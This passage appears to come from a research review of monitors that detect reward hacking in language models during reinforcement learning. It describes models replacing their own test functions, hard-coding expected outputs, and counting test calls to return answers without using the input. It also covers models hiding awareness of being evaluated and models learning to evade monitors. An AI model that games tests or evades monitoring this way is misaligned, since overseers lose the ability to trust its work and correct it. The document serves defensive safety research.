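| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
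| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each version exploited the scoring rule. If 80 per cent of a version's answers were exploits, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89, higher than several entries in the table. The perfect scores in the first row are little evidence that the monitor finds exploits, because those versions should produce almost none.

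Another weakness is that the classifiers' training labels identified which version of the model produced each activation, not whether the response was an exploit. Finetuning on exploits may change a model's style in many ways, any of which could help the classifiers tell the versions apart.

The timing of the signal differed between model families. In Llama, the scores were highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen they rose towards the end. Falcon's scores rose late when 5 or 10 per cent of its training examples were exploits, and were more even across the reasoning when that percentage was higher. These patterns held for chains of thought between 64 and 512 tokens long.

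A monitor that stops suspicious responses would therefore have much more time to act with Llama than with Qwen. But Llama's early scores may be high because the classifiers identified the exploit-trained version from its first few words, rather than because they detected a plan to exploit the task at hand.

The average score also increased with the share of exploits in the finetuning data, most steadily in Llama and Falcon. A similar increase between checkpoints might help engineers notice that a run is changing. However, the researchers finetuned each version separately on a fixed mixture, so their results do not show whether the score would rise during reinforcement learning before exploits became common.

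### Using monitors to change the training run

*Steering RL Training* tested monitors during reinforcement learning, on the coding problems where Qwen3-4B could replace its own test function. The researchers compared a perfect monitor, which correctly labelled every rollout as an exploit or not, with a linear probe and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They also weakened the perfect monitor by reversing some of its verdicts at random. In some runs they penalised flagged rollouts, and in others they excluded them from the update. They ran each combination three times.

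Penalties based on the perfect monitor kept the exploit rate after training at about zero, and leaving flagged rollouts out of the training data kept it at 0.9 per cent. Both models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Leaving out exploits did not stop the model from attempting them, because attempts with correct solutions stayed in the training data and became more common.

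The probe also worked well as a penalty. The model didn't turn to exploitation in any of the three runs, although the probe was only about 80 per cent accurate. When the penalty came from a perfect monitor degraded to 90 per cent accuracy, the model turned to exploitation in one run in three. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of exploitation, in which case it could give early warning.

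One simpler explanation is luck, which could easily account for the difference between no runs turning to exploitation and one. If each run had a one-in-three chance of turning to exploitation, all three would avoid it about 30 per cent of the time.

Nearly all of the probe's errors, about 10,000 per run, must have been false alarms, because no run with the probe penalty contained more than three exploits in its 51,200 rollouts. Honest solutions that came with their own test functions may have triggered some of them. Penalising such solutions would discourage the model from rewriting tests at all, and few rollouts in these runs attempted it. That helps prevent exploitation, but engineers cannot use a probe with thousands of false alarms for every exploit to tell when exploitation is about to begin.

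The same probe could better test the precursor idea if researchers applied it during an ordinary training run, without using its scores as a penalty. If there is a precursor, the average score should rise well before the model finds the loophole, and before the number of attempted rewrites begins to grow.

The language-model judge was less accurate. It classified 67 per cent of held-out examples correctly before training, but only about half of the answers it saw during training. Penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection, because it flagged most exploits, though it also flagged many honest answers. When the researchers instead left out the flagged rollouts, the model turned to exploitation in two of the three runs. Using the judge also reduced how much the model learned about solving the problems.

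The 2026 follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found much weaker protection across ten runs per condition. With ordinary probe or judge penalties, the model still turned to exploitation in most runs. One difference is that the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the follow-up's ordinary probe was trained on other datasets. A probe trained on exploits from earlier runs in the same environment suppressed exploitation again. Probes may therefore work best when engineers already have examples of the exploit, which they lack when it has not yet appeared. Training against any monitor also risks teaching the model to evade the monitor instead of giving up the behaviour.

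Invented examples can sometimes substitute for real ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their frozen monitor to reduce the reward for suspicious tokens and responses, and exploitation stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs. A linear probe trained on the same invented examples did about as well. Both methods required the researchers to know in advance which three tricks to expect.

A separate experiment shows that such a monitor can miss some exploits. The researchers adjusted the later model's activations during generation whenever the monitor's score was high. On 64 problems, the number of responses with one of the three tricks fell from 24 to zero, and honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14, although more responses ended without an answer. But some responses still hard-coded the expected outputs. In one, from a test with a stronger adjustment, the program counted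 how many times the tests had called it and returned the right answers in order, without using the input.

### Activation readers in production

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used to look for unwritten awareness of graders, work without examples of a particular exploit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this. On a benchmark for auditing a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the method did better than those without it.

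This makes activation readers the most promising monitors for exploits that nobody has anticipated. But their training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so their descriptions can still be misleading.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team that develops the tools made this assessment, and it has little reason to understate how well they work. The assessment suggests that, for now, engineers can treat an alarming description as a reason to inspect or regrade a rollout, but should not take the absence of such descriptions as evidence that a run is safe.

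### Warnings within a response and across training

The methods differ in what they need beforehand and in how early they have given a signal.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Earliest signal so far |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues' activation directions | A checkpoint that already exploits the grader | Many steps before sustained exploitation, but only in hindsight |
| Wu and Tang's shortcut direction | Pairs of contrasting sentences | During an exploit |
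| Ustaomeroglu and Qu's frozen monitor | Invented examples of known exploits | As the response commits to an exploit |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu's second version, trained without labels | Invented examples, plus labelled responses from a model that already exploits the grader | Before the first labelled passage in the same response |
| Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor | A model finetuned on exploits | During the response, early or late depending on the model |
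| Probe in the arithmetic experiment | Exploits from the trained model | The first few tokens of the copied answer |
| Probe in *Steering RL Training* | Examples of the same loophole | Possibly precursors, but nobody has tested this |
| Natural language autoencoders | No examples of exploits | Growing awareness of graders during training, with no established link to later exploitation |

Only Beigi and colleagues report an activation signal that appears a measured number of training steps before exploitation, and engineers could not have computed it at the time. The other monitors detect exploits that are already present or, at best, give a short warning within the response. For a known exploit, that may still be enough to block a bad answer or keep it from earning reward.

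The frozen monitor is the best candidate for a warning across training steps, because engineers can prepare it before the run and apply it to every checkpoint. They could track its scores on responses that contain no exploit, where a rise might mean that the model had begun to consider exploits it was not yet using. They should compare the monitor with a text search, a language model that reads the reasoning, and a count of exploits by an additional grader. If the monitor predicted the start of exploitation better than all three in runs not used to build it, engineers would have good reason to read activations for early warning.
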